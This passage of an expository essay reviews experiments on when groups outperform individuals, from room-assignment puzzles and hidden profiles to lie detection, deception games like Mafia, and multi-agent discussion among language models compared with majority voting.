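The race game and the company game differ in too many ways for a comparison to show what difficulty alone does to a team. Almaatouq and colleagues used a single task that they could make harder without changing its nature, and tested 196 teams on it, compared with 12 in the race game.

### Students, rooms and constraints

The task is to assign students to rooms. Each student gives each room a point value, and the aim is to maximize the total. There are also constraints. For example, students A and J may not share a room or live in adjacent ones. Each broken constraint subtracts 100 points from the total.

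An easy version has six students, four rooms and two constraints, while a hard one has 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints. If any number of students can share a room, there are 4⁶ = 4,096 ways to assign them in the easy version and 8¹⁸, or about 18 million billion, in the hard one. Solvers also can't rely on improving an assignment one move at a time, because they may reach a point where moving any one student lowers the total but moving three at once would raise it.

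The number of possible assignments is only a rough guide to a puzzle's difficulty, because the constraints matter too. The researchers therefore ranked the puzzles by how much work a commercial optimisation program had to do to find the best assignment. The program measures its work in "ticks", and with the same settings it needs the same number for a given puzzle however fast the computer is. From the lowest to the highest of five difficulty levels, people's average time rose from about two minutes to six, and their average score fell from about 95 to 85 per cent of the maximum.

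Two people who disagree about which room assignment is better can settle the matter by adding up the points. But neither can easily show that no better assignment exists, so it is hard to prove that the group should stop looking.

### Faster, but not more accurate

In the first phase of the experiment, 1,200 people recruited online solved five puzzles alone. In the second, 828 of them worked either alone or in groups of three. The researchers balanced the two conditions for skill, then formed the groups at random. Each person or group had up to ten minutes for each of five new puzzles, one at each level. Group members exchanged text messages and could move different students at the same time. Complete data came from 234 individuals and 196 groups.

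The researchers compared groups with the member of a nominal group whom a manager would pick from first-phase results, based on the highest scores, the shortest times or the greatest efficiency (score divided by time). They also compared groups with a random member of a nominal group.

On the easiest puzzles, groups were considerably less efficient than the people such a manager would select, but on the hardest they were more efficient than all of those people, including the most efficient individual. This advantage over even the best individual, called strong synergy, appeared only when the task was complex.

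But the gain was in speed, not correctness. Groups finished the hardest puzzles about as quickly as the fastest individuals. Their solutions scored higher than a random individual's but slightly lower than the highest-scoring individual's. This last gap was less than a sixth of a standard deviation and only just significant (p = 0.047), so groups may have been about as accurate as the best scorers, but there is no sign that they were more accurate.

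Efficiency in this task depends mostly on time, because most scores fell between 80 and 100 per cent of the maximum, while times could range from one to ten minutes. An 80 per cent solution submitted after one minute earns 80 points a minute, while a perfect solution that takes two minutes earns only 50. Groups were more efficient on the hardest puzzles because they were as quick as the fastest individuals and found better solutions than those individuals did.

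The measure also counts elapsed time, not labour. A three-person group that takes six minutes uses 18 minutes of its members' time, whereas a manager who gives the puzzle to one person leaves the other two free. If all three worked separately, the manager could add up the points for each solution and submit the best. That would set a higher standard for accuracy than the score of one person picked in advance, which groups already failed to match.

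### Where the time went

The software recorded when people made each move, so the researchers could divide every attempt into four stages.

| Stage | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|
| From the start to the first solution | Faster at every level |
| From the first solution to the best one found | Slower than the fastest and most efficient individuals on the easiest puzzle, faster than them on the hardest |
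| From the best solution to the last one tried | Slower at every level |
| From the last solution to submitting it | Slower at every level |

Solvers spent most of their time in the second stage, which was also the only stage in which groups' advantage grew as the puzzles got harder. In the last two stages, groups spent extra time, and the amount was roughly the same at every level of difficulty. This process loss was greater than the time they had saved earlier if the puzzle was easy, but not if it was hard.

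It is unclear why groups reached their best solution sooner on hard puzzles. Members may have divided the work, or taken turns so that one person moved students while the others thought about the next move. Some chat messages also suggest that groups settled for a solution they considered good enough, which, if common, would explain part of the gain in speed.

Groups often kept moving students after finding their best solution and ended up with a worse one. They failed to submit their best solution about 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 6 per cent for the highest-scoring individuals. These losses look avoidable, since anyone can compare two assignments by adding up the points. The researchers suggest letting groups save their best solution and return to it. They also suggest giving one member the power to submit, which should shorten the last stage.

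Better record-keeping would have closed only part of the gap in scores. Even the best solutions that groups found, whether or not they submitted them, were no better than those of the highest-scoring individuals. This puzzled the researchers, because groups tried more assignments, worked faster and explored a wider range. Three people sharing a board will naturally try more assignments than one person, but apparently this didn't help them find better ones. The best individuals may need fewer trials because they can judge a move in their heads before making it. Members of a group may also want different things, such as a high score or an early finish. Lack of time probably doesn't explain the result, since most groups and individuals submitted well before the ten minutes were up.

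The same groups provided evidence on who should be in a team. *The Effects of Group Composition and Dynamics on Collective Performance* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2023) found that members' average skill at the puzzle predicted performance better than all the other measured factors combined. Those factors included social perceptiveness, which some earlier studies had suggested matters more to a group than its members' skill. The researchers had tested it in the first phase by showing everyone 36 pictures of people's eyes and asking which of four words described the emotion.

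They also found that groups that talked more were less efficient, because any improvement in their solutions was too small to make up for the time. Groups whose members took turns were considerably faster. As with the nonogram teams that sent many messages and did worse, the result doesn't prove that talking made groups less efficient, since a group that is stuck has more to talk about.

### Sharing the load

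Educational psychologists had already predicted that groups would do relatively better on complex tasks. A person's working memory can hold only about four new pieces of information at once, and it loses them within 30 seconds unless the person rehearses them. Kirschner, Paas and Kirschner (2011), in *Task complexity as a driver for collaborative learning efficiency*, argue that people in a group can divide the pieces among themselves. Nine pieces overload one person, but three people can take three each. This advantage on complex problems is called the collective working memory effect. However, group members also have to spend effort on telling each other what they know and coordinating what they do. On a problem with only three pieces, that effort gains them nothing, because one person could have managed alone.

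The researchers tested the idea with 83 Dutch pupils, about 15 years old, who learned to solve problems about heredity either alone or in groups. To predict a child's eye colour, for example, a pupil might have to combine the mother's eye colour, the father's and the fact that brown is dominant over blue. The simple problems had three such pieces of information and the complex ones had nine. As predicted, pupils learned to solve the complex problems more efficiently in groups and the simple ones more efficiently alone.

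Here, however, "efficiency" meant performance relative to the mental effort pupils reported, regardless of time. It was calculated as (P − R)/√2, where P is a pupil's performance and R is the reported effort, each measured in standard deviations from the average. A pupil could score 0.71 by performing at the average level and reporting effort one standard deviation below average, or by performing one standard deviation above average and reporting average effort. Groups can therefore score higher on this measure without getting more answers right.

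What pupils already know should also matter. According to *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory*, collaboration helps when a task is too much for one person's working memory and the group's members don't yet have the relevant knowledge. If they already have it, collaboration is unnecessary and can do harm.

An experiment with 134 fifth-graders seems to have given the opposite result. Wang, Li and Liu (2026), in *Boundary conditions of collaborative learning using worked-examples*, taught all the pupils for 20 minutes how to derive formulas for the areas of shapes, but showed only half how to apply the formulas. The pupils then studied further examples, either alone or in groups, nearly all of which had three members. When the examples were complex, working together improved performance on similar problems only among pupils who had been shown how to apply the formulas.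 On less similar problems, it brought no reliable benefit to either half.

Both claims could still be true, because even the better-prepared pupils were hardly experts after 20 minutes. Perhaps pupils benefit from a partner when they know enough to follow the partner's reasoning, which is one of Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for demonstrability, but not so much that they don't need a partner.

### The same task by video call

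In *Better together?*, Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026) tested the collective working memory effect with the room assignment task. Their 85 participants, mostly students in the Netherlands, worked alone or in groups of three on a video call with cameras and microphones on. Each participant worked on either simple puzzles (six students, four rooms and two constraints) or complex ones (eight students, six rooms and eight constraints).

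| | Simple puzzles | Complex puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Average score, individuals | 94% | 94% |
| Average score, groups | 100% | 90% |
| Reported effort from 1 to 9, individuals | 3.1 | 5.0 |
| Reported effort from 1 to 9, groups | 3.3 | 4.6 |

Groups did better than individuals on the simple puzzles (p = 0.002) and worse on the complex ones, the reverse of what the researchers expected. The second difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052).

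Even that p-value overstates the evidence. Each group condition had 21 people in seven groups, and each group produced one joint solution, but the statistical test counted all 21 people as independent. With seven groups, the four-point deficit on the complex puzzles has a standard error of nearly four points, so it could easily be due to chance. The gain on the simple puzzles is more convincing, because all seven groups got full or almost full marks.

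The researchers compared groups with the average individual rather than with the best of three people. Judging by the spread of individual scores, the best of three would have averaged about 98 per cent on either kind of puzzle. The groups at least matched this on the simple puzzles and probably fell short of it on the complex ones.

The complex puzzles were also not very hard. Individuals scored as well on them as on the simple ones, though they reported more effort. Eight students can go into six rooms in about 1.7 million ways, far fewer than 18 million billion. So the experiment provides little evidence about the hardest puzzles, where Almaatouq and colleagues found their effect. Nederhand and colleagues also didn't record how long people took, so they couldn't check whether groups were faster.

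The results do conflict on scores, since the groups in Almaatouq and colleagues' experiment scored higher than the average individual at every level. If the deficit on the video calls is real, the set-up may explain it. One member shared a screen for the group, and Nederhand and colleagues suggest that this person may have taken over while the others made less effort. In the earlier experiment, all three members could move students themselves. The video groups were more like the nonogram teams in which only the leader could mark cells, and those teams also gained little from extra members.

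### Twenty tasks at once

Experiments that each use only one task make it hard to tell whether conflicting results reflect the tasks or something else. Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026), in *The Task Space*, therefore ran many tasks under the same conditions. They first collected 102 tasks from published experiments and recruited 121 people online to answer questions about them, such as whether a task has an objectively correct solution, whether members can usefully work on separate parts, and whether the others would accept the right answer if someone explained it. Most of the questions had yes-or-no answers, and averaging about 23 people's answers gave each task a rating between 0 and 1.

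The 24 features come from five older schemes for classifying tasks, including Laughlin and Ellis's conditions for demonstrability. The ratings place each task in a 24-dimensional "Task Space", where researchers can measure how similar any two tasks are.

Hu and colleagues then built 20 of the tasks at three levels of complexity and recruited 1,231 people to do them. 193 people worked alone, and the rest formed 134 groups of three and 106 groups of six. The 20 tasks, three levels and two group sizes gave 120 conditions for comparing groups with individuals. In each, the researchers divided the groups' score by that of either a random member or the best member of a nominal group, so a ratio of 1 means the two did equally well.

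Groups beat their average member in 19 of the 20 tasks and in 93 per cent of conditions. They beat their best member in only five tasks and 26 per cent of conditions. Depending on the condition, groups ranged from three times worse than their best member to 60 per cent better. The best member was whoever turned out to score highest, which is the harder standard.

In room assignment, groups again beat the average member but not the best one. Their lead over the average member again grew with complexity, at least for groups of three. In Whac-a-Mole, an arcade-style game in which players hit moles as they pop up, groups did worse relative to both the average and the best member as the task became more complex, possibly because a game of quick reactions leaves little time to coordinate. Complexity therefore doesn't always favour teams. It may do so in planning tasks such as room assignment and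 the race game, but other kinds of task need to be tested separately.

Other results also differed between tasks that seem similar. Groups beat their best member at making words from letters but not at writing advertisements, although the psychologist Joseph McGrath's widely used scheme classifies both as the same type of task, generating ideas. Groups did very well on one memory task, Recall Association, but showed no such advantage on another, Recall Word Lists. They did not beat their best member at judging the motion of dots, although Bahrami and colleagues' pairs had done so when looking for a patch of higher contrast. Group advantage varied almost as much within McGrath's types as across all the tasks.

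### Predicting the result on a new task

If the 24 features capture what matters about a task, they should predict how groups will do on an untried one. Hu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the results of 15 tasks and used it to predict the results of the other five. The model was a regression that shrinks the weights of unhelpful variables towards zero, which reduces the risk of fitting chance patterns. It used the ratings, the group size and the level of complexity, and included interactions between any two of these.

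The researchers compared it with two models based on McGrath's scheme and with a baseline that always predicted the average result of the first 15 tasks. The table shows the typical size of the errors, calculated as the square root of the average squared error.

| Information about the task | Error in predicting the lead over the best member | Error in predicting the lead over the average member |
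|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.4 | about 0.8 |
| McGrath's task types | 0.37 | 0.77 |
| Ratings on McGrath's features only | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Ratings on all 24 features | 0.28 | 0.58 |

Knowing a task's type was no better than knowing nothing about it. The full set of ratings did significantly better than either of McGrath's versions. MIT Sloan's *How can managers best design teams and tasks?* (2026) reports that the task accounts for about 40 to 43 per cent of the variance in the outcome. This fits the drop in squared error from 0.37² to 0.28², which is about 43 per cent.

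That is a real improvement, but a manager couldn't rely on it for a single decision. The model's typical error is 0.28, so a group predicted to beat its best member by 10 per cent might well do 18 per cent worse than that member. The result also depends on which five tasks the researchers held back. Their significance tests repeatedly resampled the results from those five, which doesn't show how the model would do on five others. The remaining 15 tasks are few for a model with 26 variables and 325 possible interactions between them, so its success on new tasks is more informative than the exact weight it gives any one feature.

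### Answers that a group can check

To find out which features the model relied on, the researchers shuffled the values of one feature at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became. The most important feature was whether the task has a demonstrably correct answer, a measure that combined seven closely related ratings. Shuffling it changed the error by about 20 per cent for predictions of the group's lead over its best member and 15 per cent for its lead over the average member. Groups did relatively better when answers were demonstrable and when members could work on separate parts, and worse when it was uncertain whether a solution would work.

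Groups had one of their largest advantages on anagrams, which have clear answers, and one of their smallest on a moral reasoning task. This supports what the experiments with logic puzzles suggested, over a much wider range of tasks. But groups didn't beat their best member at room assignment, even though it also has a correct answer, perhaps because they can't recognise the best assignment when they have it.

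Creativity came second in importance, at just over 10 per cent, and was also associated with a larger group advantage. This is surprising because earlier research found that people produce fewer ideas in a group than separately. It also seems to conflict with MIT Sloan's summary that individuals tended to outperform teams on more creative or open-ended tasks.

Part of the answer is that creative tasks differ in how easily a group can check its ideas. Making words from letters takes some imagination, but anyone can tell whether a word is real, so members can add to a common list. A group writing an advertisement has to discuss whether each idea is any good. In Knowledge at Wharton's *When do teams outperform individuals*, Hu says that pooling different perspectives on an ambiguous problem can be very inefficient and lead to conflict.

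The other part is the choice of benchmark. Earlier researchers had compared a group's ideas with all the different ideas that the same number of people produced separately. Hu and colleagues compared them with the ideas of the best person alone. Suppose three people working separately list 10, 9 and 8 words, with 20 different words among them. If they list 16 words as a group, they beat their best member by 60 per cent but find four fewer words than they did separately.

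For a list, the truth-wins benchmark credits the group with every item that at least one member would have found alone. In a task of thinking of categories for foods, groups produced 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual, but Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this was too few to show an advantage over combining separate work. So on some of the five tasks where groups beat their best member, they may have won only because several people can write a longer list than one.

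Hu and colleagues also didn't vary the features independently. Tasks with demonstrable answers may differ from the rest in other ways that help groups, and a statistical model can only partly separate these influences. Amir and colleagues came closer to isolating demonstrability with their two network problems, but their groups were simulated. A more direct test would give real teams the same puzzle, provide only some of them with a tool for checking answers, and compare how often teams with and without the tool adopt a correct answer that a member has found.

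## Split information, liars and dishonest members

In most of the experiments so far, teammates saw the same problem and wanted the same result. Real committees often lack one or both of these advantages. Members may know different facts, the people they question may lie, and some members may want the committee to get the answer wrong.

### A better candidate whom nobody prefers

Suppose three people must choose between candidates A and B. Seven facts favour A and four favour B, all equally important. All three people know the four facts for B, but they share only one of the facts for A. The other six are split, two to each member.

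| | Facts for A | Facts for B |
|---|---|---|
| Known to each member | 3 | 4 |
| Known to the three together | 7 | 4 |

In what psychologists call a hidden profile, information is split among the members of a group so that each member alone prefers B, although A is clearly better. The truth-wins benchmark is zero because no member working alone would choose A, yet the group could choose A every time if its members told each other everything they knew.

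In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985), Stasser and Titus asked groups of four students to choose between three candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while the others had four of each. In some groups, every member read all of these points. In the others, each member read only two of A's good points but all of his bad ones. The experimenters warned everyone that their teammates might have information they lacked, then collected the descriptions, so the students had to discuss the candidates from memory.

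| | Members who preferred A beforehand | Groups that chose A |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone read everything | 67% | 83% |
| Split facts, slanted towards B | 25% | 24% |
| Split facts, slanted towards B for half the group and C for the other half | 21% | 12% |

*Process gains in group decision making* uses the average member as the standard for a group's potential, and groups with split facts did no better than that. Seven of these 38 groups chose A, and each of the seven had at least two members who had preferred him from the start. By chance alone, about nine of the 38 groups would have two such members. So there is no sign that any group discovered A's merits by talking.

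Later experiments mostly had similar results. In 2012 Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of hidden profiles, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned more shared facts than unshared ones, by a very large margin of about two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were about eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. That figure is probably an odds ratio. In that case, if fully informed groups succeeded 80 per cent of the time (odds of 4 to 1), groups with a hidden profile would succeed 33 per cent of the time (odds of 1 to 2).

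### Why shared facts dominate

Part of the explanation is that a fact is more likely to come up when more members know it. If each member has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact he knows, a fact that all three know comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³ = 0.66, but a fact that only one knows comes up with probability 0.3. In the example with two candidates, the group would on average hear 2.6 of the four facts for B and 2.5 of the seven facts for A.

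That alone doesn't necessarily mislead anyone, because hearing a familiar fact again adds nothing. Each member would also learn 1.2 new facts for A on average, and so finish with 4.2 facts for A and 4 for B. But Stasser and Titus argue that people tend to bring up facts that support the candidate they already prefer. If this halves the chance that they mention a fact for A, each member finishes with 3.6 facts for A, and the group chooses B.

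The students' memories fit this account. After the discussion, members of groups with split facts remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had already read, but not significantly more of his bad points, many of which would have been new to them. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes, in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, also list information overload among the causes researchers have proposed.

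Experts also tend to discuss shared information more than information only one member has. Larson, Christensen and colleagues (1998), in *Diagnosing groups*, gave teams of three physicians two hypothetical cases and split some of the information among them. The physicians were more likely to mention the shared information, and they mentioned it earlier. Discussing shared information may also do little to improve decisions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. They found that only the amount of unshared information the groups discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

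Laughlin and Ellis's second condition for demonstrability is that there is enough information to find the answer. In a hidden profile, the group as a whole meets this condition but no single member does, so nobody can demonstrate the answer at the start.

Stasser and Titus expected groups to share more information if their members disagreed at the outset, but groups divided between candidates B and C did no better than the others. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues got a different result in 2006 with 135 groups of three. Groups that disagreed at the outset chose the right candidate more often than groups that agreed, even when no member had initially preferred that candidate. They did better still when one member had preferred the right candidate from the start.

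Assigning a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option can also help. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups that did this made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal friction. Similar experiments suggest that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger.

Groups may also share more if their members already know each other. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale had groups identify the culprit in a case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had all the clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when critical clues were split. Strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information.

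### Catching liars together

A group that shares all its information can still go wrong if some of it is false. Klein and Epley (2015), in *Group discussion improves lie detection*, note that people in experiments detect lies only slightly better than chance, even when they are trained professionals. They ran four experiments to test whether people do better in groups of three.

Quartz's *Research shows how you can tell if someone is lying* describes the first two experiments, in which individuals and groups watched ten videos of people making statements and judged whether each was true. The third used clips from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which contestants try to work out whether others are lying, for prizes of up to about £100,000. The fourth tested whether discussion itself made a difference. Scientific American's *Lie Detection Is a Team Sport* reports that groups caught up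 to 62 per cent of lies, while the best average for individuals in any experiment was 54 per cent.

Counting votes would not produce a gap that large. If three people each catch 54 per cent of lies independently, a majority of them will catch 56 per cent. Klein and Epley also ruled out vote counting with their own data, writing in a summary quoted in MindBlog's *Groups are better lie detectors than individuals* (2015) that the advantage came from discussion, not from statistically combining individual opinions. According to the National Law Review, groups were not simply deferring to their best lie-spotter either.

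Hamlin, Bolger and colleagues report in *Structured Groups Make More Accurate Veracity Judgments Than Individuals* that Klein and Epley's groups were as good as individuals at recognising true statements, so the groups did not catch more lies simply by being more suspicious of everyone. The overall gain is modest because the groups improved only on lies. If half of all statements are lies, catching an extra eight percentage points of them raises total accuracy by four points.

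Other researchers have had mixed results. Hamlin and colleagues list a 2004 experiment by Mark Frank and colleagues with the same pattern, and a 2015 experiment in which established groups beat individuals. Pairs did no better than individuals in a third experiment, and groups of three to six did no better in a fourth, although the fourth used only two speakers.

Hamlin and colleagues' own experiment found a small benefit from written advice. They asked 250 people to judge whether 16 written accounts of holidays were true; half were invented. Most then saw the verdicts and reasons of one to 13 earlier readers and could change their minds. Accuracy rose by one percentage point among those who saw one opinion and by about four points among those who saw 13, but the effect of the number of opinions was not statistically significant.

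These participants made poor use of the advice. The opinions they saw were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their own final answers were right only 68 per cent of the time. They would have done slightly better by copying one earlier reader at random. The number of opinions that disagreed with them made no difference to whether they changed their minds, so they weren't simply following the majority.

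Discussion may help people judge false news stories as well as lying speakers. Carbone, Marcatto and Ferrante (2026), in *Thinking together*, had 111 students rate two real and two false stories, then reconsider some of them alone in writing and others in six-minute discussions in groups of three. On a six-point scale, accuracy on false stories rose from 3.84 to 4.35 after discussion. The 0.2-point rise after solitary reflection was not significant.

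Ratings of the real stories became slightly less accurate, though this could be chance. The students may therefore have become partly more sceptical of all the stories and partly better at telling real ones from false ones. Two false stories are too few to show how well the result would hold for other false stories.

In lie detection, the missing condition is an agreed system of reasoning. A member who rightly distrusts a speaker can point to a hesitation or an odd detail, but the others have no reliable way to tell whether it indicates a lie.

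### Witnesses who profit from a lie

A group can record a falsehood even when every member knows the truth. Camera, Garratt and Monnet (2024), in *Truth by Consensus*, study this problem with what they call the consensus game:

1. Each player gets a label, heads or tails, which works like a bet.
2. All the players see the same side of a coin.
3. Each player privately reports heads or tails, and the majority report becomes the official result.
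4. Players whose label matches the official result earn $6, and the rest earn $1.

A player's report, like a juror's vote, affects the result only if it decides the majority, and then he gains by reporting his own label. A self-interested player therefore has no reason to report anything else. If everyone reasons this way, the official result is the label most players have, whatever the coin shows.

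Paying players extra for agreeing with the majority doesn't solve this, because everyone then wants to report what they expect the others to report. Telling the truth becomes stable, since someone who lies alone loses the bonus, but it is equally stable for everyone to report heads whatever the coin shows. Without a trusted observer, payments can depend only on the reports, so the organiser can't reward the truth itself. The game's impossibility result is that majority consensus can't guarantee a true record when players are self-interested.

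A few honest players may not be enough to change the outcome. Suppose a share η of players have a label that differs from the coin, so they would gain from the lie, and a share τ of those players always tell the truth. The lie still wins if η(1 − τ) is more than one half. If η is two-thirds, for example, the lie wins unless at least a quarter of those players are honest.

Camera and colleagues tested the game on 120 students in groups of three or 15. In the first stage, without labels, players earned more if they matched the majority, and the majority always reported the coin correctly. The researchers then added labels. In the final stage, they replaced one dollar of the payment for a matching label with a dollar for agreeing with the majority. The table shows how often the official result was true in the two stages with labels.

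| | Most players gained from the truth | Most players gained from a lie |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus for agreeing, groups of three | 97% | 27% |
| No bonus for agreeing, groups of 15 | 100% | 16% |
| Bonus for agreeing, groups of three | 100% | 13% |
| Bonus for agreeing, groups of 15 | 100% | 0% |

People lied less than pure self-interest would predict. But when most players could gain from a lie, 62 per cent of reports were still false, and the bonus raised that to 74 per cent. When most reports are false, adding witnesses doesn't help, as with Condorcet's voters.

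Every player knew the answer, so the truth-wins benchmark was 100 per cent. The players could all recognise the truth and had all the information they needed, but the fourth condition failed because many of them had no motive to tell the truth. The reports were anonymous and the players couldn't talk to each other, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would tell the same lie face to face.

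### A deceiver in the room

The party game Mafia, also called Werewolf, puts secret deceivers among honest players. At night, the mafia members eliminate someone. By day, all surviving players discuss who the mafia might be and vote to eliminate one person. The honest players, called bystanders, win if they eliminate every mafia member. The mafia win once there are as many of them as bystanders.

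Two of the conditions for demonstrability fail here. The bystanders don't have enough information to identify the mafia, and the only players who know the answer want to hide it.

Ibraheem, Zhou and DeNero (2022), in *Putting the Con in Context*, analysed 44 games that strangers played online by text message. Most games had about ten players, including two mafia members. The bystanders won about a third of the games, and the mafia won the rest.

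Comparing the bystanders' results with random voting can help show whether discussion helped. In a ten-player game, nine players are left on the first day, so a random vote removes a mafia member 2 times in 9. Over all possible sequences of votes, random voting gives the bystanders a 30 per cent chance of winning. The real bystanders won only slightly more often, and with only 44 games the difference could easily be luck.

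This comparison is a little unfair to the bystanders, because real mafia members can vote together against a bystander. The baseline also depends heavily on whether the number of players is odd or even, according to *A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (2010). With nine players it is only 16 per cent. Still, the results show little sign that the discussions helped the bystanders much.

One reason may be that honest players who search hard for the mafia look suspicious themselves. In a sample of the games, mafia members accused others about twice as often as bystanders did. Ibraheem and colleagues trained a language model to spot the mafia from what players wrote, and in one game its top suspect was a bystander who had kept accusing people.

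A small group of deceivers can have about the same chance of winning as a much larger group. In *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, Yao (2008) proved that this happens in a version of Mafia without special roles when the number of mafia members is on the order of the square root of the total number of players. In a game with 10,000 players, that is on the order of 100 mafia members, or 1 per cent of the players.

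Honest players do better when some of them can check facts. In common versions of Werewolf, a player called the seer can secretly learn someone's role each night. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) reports that in 51 such games between people, 76.7 per cent of honest players' votes were for a werewolf. The honest side won 49 per cent of the 18,847 games in *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024). Other special roles also affect these results, and the players may have been more experienced than the strangers in Ibraheem and colleagues' games, so the seer can't explain the whole difference.

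Honest players also won about half the time in a game that gave them a different kind of evidence. In the experiment described in *Nonverbal Behaviors “Speak” Relational Messages of Dominance, Trust, and Composure*, groups of six to eight went on missions that hidden spies tried to sabotage, so a failed mission was a clue. The honest players, called villagers, won 28 games. Given the group sizes, the 379 players must have played between 48 and 63 games in total.

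In *Detecting ulterior motives from verbal cues in group deliberations* (Dunbar, Burgoon and colleagues, 2023), the honest members of each group, unlike players of Mafia, didn't know that anyone was lying. Groups of four or five students met by video to choose whom to hire. Everyone saw the candidates' CVs, but each member also had private notes from an interview with a different candidate. Two members of each group were spies, who would earn a bonus if the group hired one of the two worst candidates and were free to lie about their notes.

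The spies won in half of the 22 groups. In a group of five, they already had two votes, so they needed to convince only one honest member. Honest members still ranked the two best candidates first on average after the discussion, but one of the worst had risen to third place.

At the end, honest members rated the spies slightly less trustworthy than they rated each other, at 3.67 against 3.92 out of 5. In the groups where the spies won, the ratings did not differ significantly. Successful spies often waited for someone else to speak well of a bad candidate and then agreed. The researchers analysed the conversations of ten groups where the spies won. In four of them, an honest member was the first to turn the discussion in favour of the bad candidate the group eventually chose.

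## Teams of language models

A researcher can run several copies of a language model, or several different models, and have them discuss a question. Models can answer the same question again with no memory of their last attempt, so the researcher can easily measure what each member of a group would have done alone.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Each model answers the question alone.
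2. Each model receives the others' answers and reasons.
3. Each model answers again, and may change its mind.
4. After one or more rounds of steps 2 and 3, the most common answer becomes the group's answer.

"Multi-agent discussion" is a clearer name for this than "debate", the term many papers use, because no model has to defend a side and there is no judge. Yilun Du and colleagues proposed an early version in 2023.

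A group of language models that discuss a question has to beat two baselines, its best single model, which a user could ask instead, and a majority vote over as many independent answers as the group has models. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model asked the same question five times may give several different answers. If its mistakes vary more than its correct answers do, a vote will remove many of them without any discussion. Comparing discussion with this vote still favors discussion, because five models that each answer and then talk for two rounds produce 15 answers, while the vote uses only five. The truth-wins benchmark is at least as high as either baseline, since it counts every question that any member got right alone.

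### Discussion against voting

Choi and colleagues tested two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, in groups of five copies on seven sets of questions covering subjects such as arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Discussion, two rounds | 73.8% | 69.3% |
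| Discussion, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.6% |
| Vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |

The vote did best with both models, and longer discussions did worse than short ones. Groups in which a central model merged all the answers did worse than a single model.

The averages combine very different results for maths and other subjects. With Qwen, the vote's whole lead over two rounds of discussion comes from the two maths tests. On simple arithmetic, one model alone was right 81 per cent of the time and the vote 99 per cent, but groups scored 76 per cent after two rounds of discussion and 67 per cent after three. On the other five tests, two rounds of discussion scored about one point higher than the vote with Qwen and one point lower with Llama, so they roughly tied, though discussion took more computation. The two methods also tied on two tests with a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B.

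### The martingale argument

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues model discussion as a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value. A gambler's money is a martingale if every bet is fair. A small example with three identical models and two possible answers shows how the argument works:

1. Represent each model's belief by counts, say 3 for the right answer and 2 for the wrong one. It then gives the right answer with probability 3/5, or 0.6.
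2. The three models answer independently. On average, 1.8 of the three answers are right.
3. Each model adds the three answers, including its own, to its counts. If k of them were right, it will now answer correctly with probability (3 + k)/8.
4. The average of that probability is (3 + 1.8)/8 = 0.6, exactly what it was before.

If all three models are right, the probability rises to 0.75, and if all three are wrong, it falls to 0.375. The rises and falls cancel when weighted by how often they happen. The same calculation applies to every later round, so a member's expected accuracy stays at 60 per cent however long the discussion lasts.

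The accuracy of the three models' majority vote falls slightly, from 64.8 per cent before the discussion to 64.2 per cent after one round, because all three have learned from the same answers and are now more likely to be wrong together. This probably explains part of the loss of accuracy on arithmetic, where the vote had gained so much from independent errors. It can't easily explain all of it, since the groups ended up much less accurate than a single model.

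The theorem assumes that a model's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the models it hears from, including itself. Identical copies that all hear each other meet this condition. In a mixed group, a weak model should improve on average and a strong one should get worse, although Choi and colleagues show that a measure of the whole group's belief is still a martingale.

A more important limitation is that step 3 counts answers and ignores the reasons for them. If a model found sound arguments more persuasive than unsound ones, it would tend to move towards the truth, and the theorem would no longer apply. Trouche and colleagues' experiments with printed arguments showed that people can respond to arguments in this way. The theorem therefore describes what happens when models treat each other's answers only as votes. Choi and colleagues found that members' average accuracy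 stayed roughly flat from round to round, which suggests that these small models came close to treating answers that way.

They also measured how much a drift towards the truth would help. When they made each copy of Qwen2.5-7B keep any right answer it gave, groups averaged 83 per cent accuracy after five rounds, compared with 71 per cent in ordinary discussion. That rule only works if someone already knows the answers. A practical substitute, in which models tended to keep or copy the majority's answer, reached about 76 per cent, just below the plain vote.

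### Knights, knaves and spies

Discussion did far better in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, November 2025), which used a logic puzzle. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. Each character makes a statement, such as that two of the others have the same role, and the solver must work out everyone's role. An answer is easy to check against the statements.

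The default team had a strong model (GPT-5-nano), a middling one (Qwen-turbo) and a weak one (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Each model first proposed a full solution. The team then discussed the characters one at a time, and after each discussion every model could revise its whole solution. Finally, the models voted on each character's role, and a stronger model, such as GPT-5, broke ties. The table shows how often teams of three solved the whole puzzle.

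| | 4 characters | 6 characters | 8 characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member before discussion | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Vote before discussion | 17% | 6% | 3% |
| Vote after discussion | 69% | 47% | 36% |
| Truth-wins benchmark | at least 71% | at least 69% | at least 61% |

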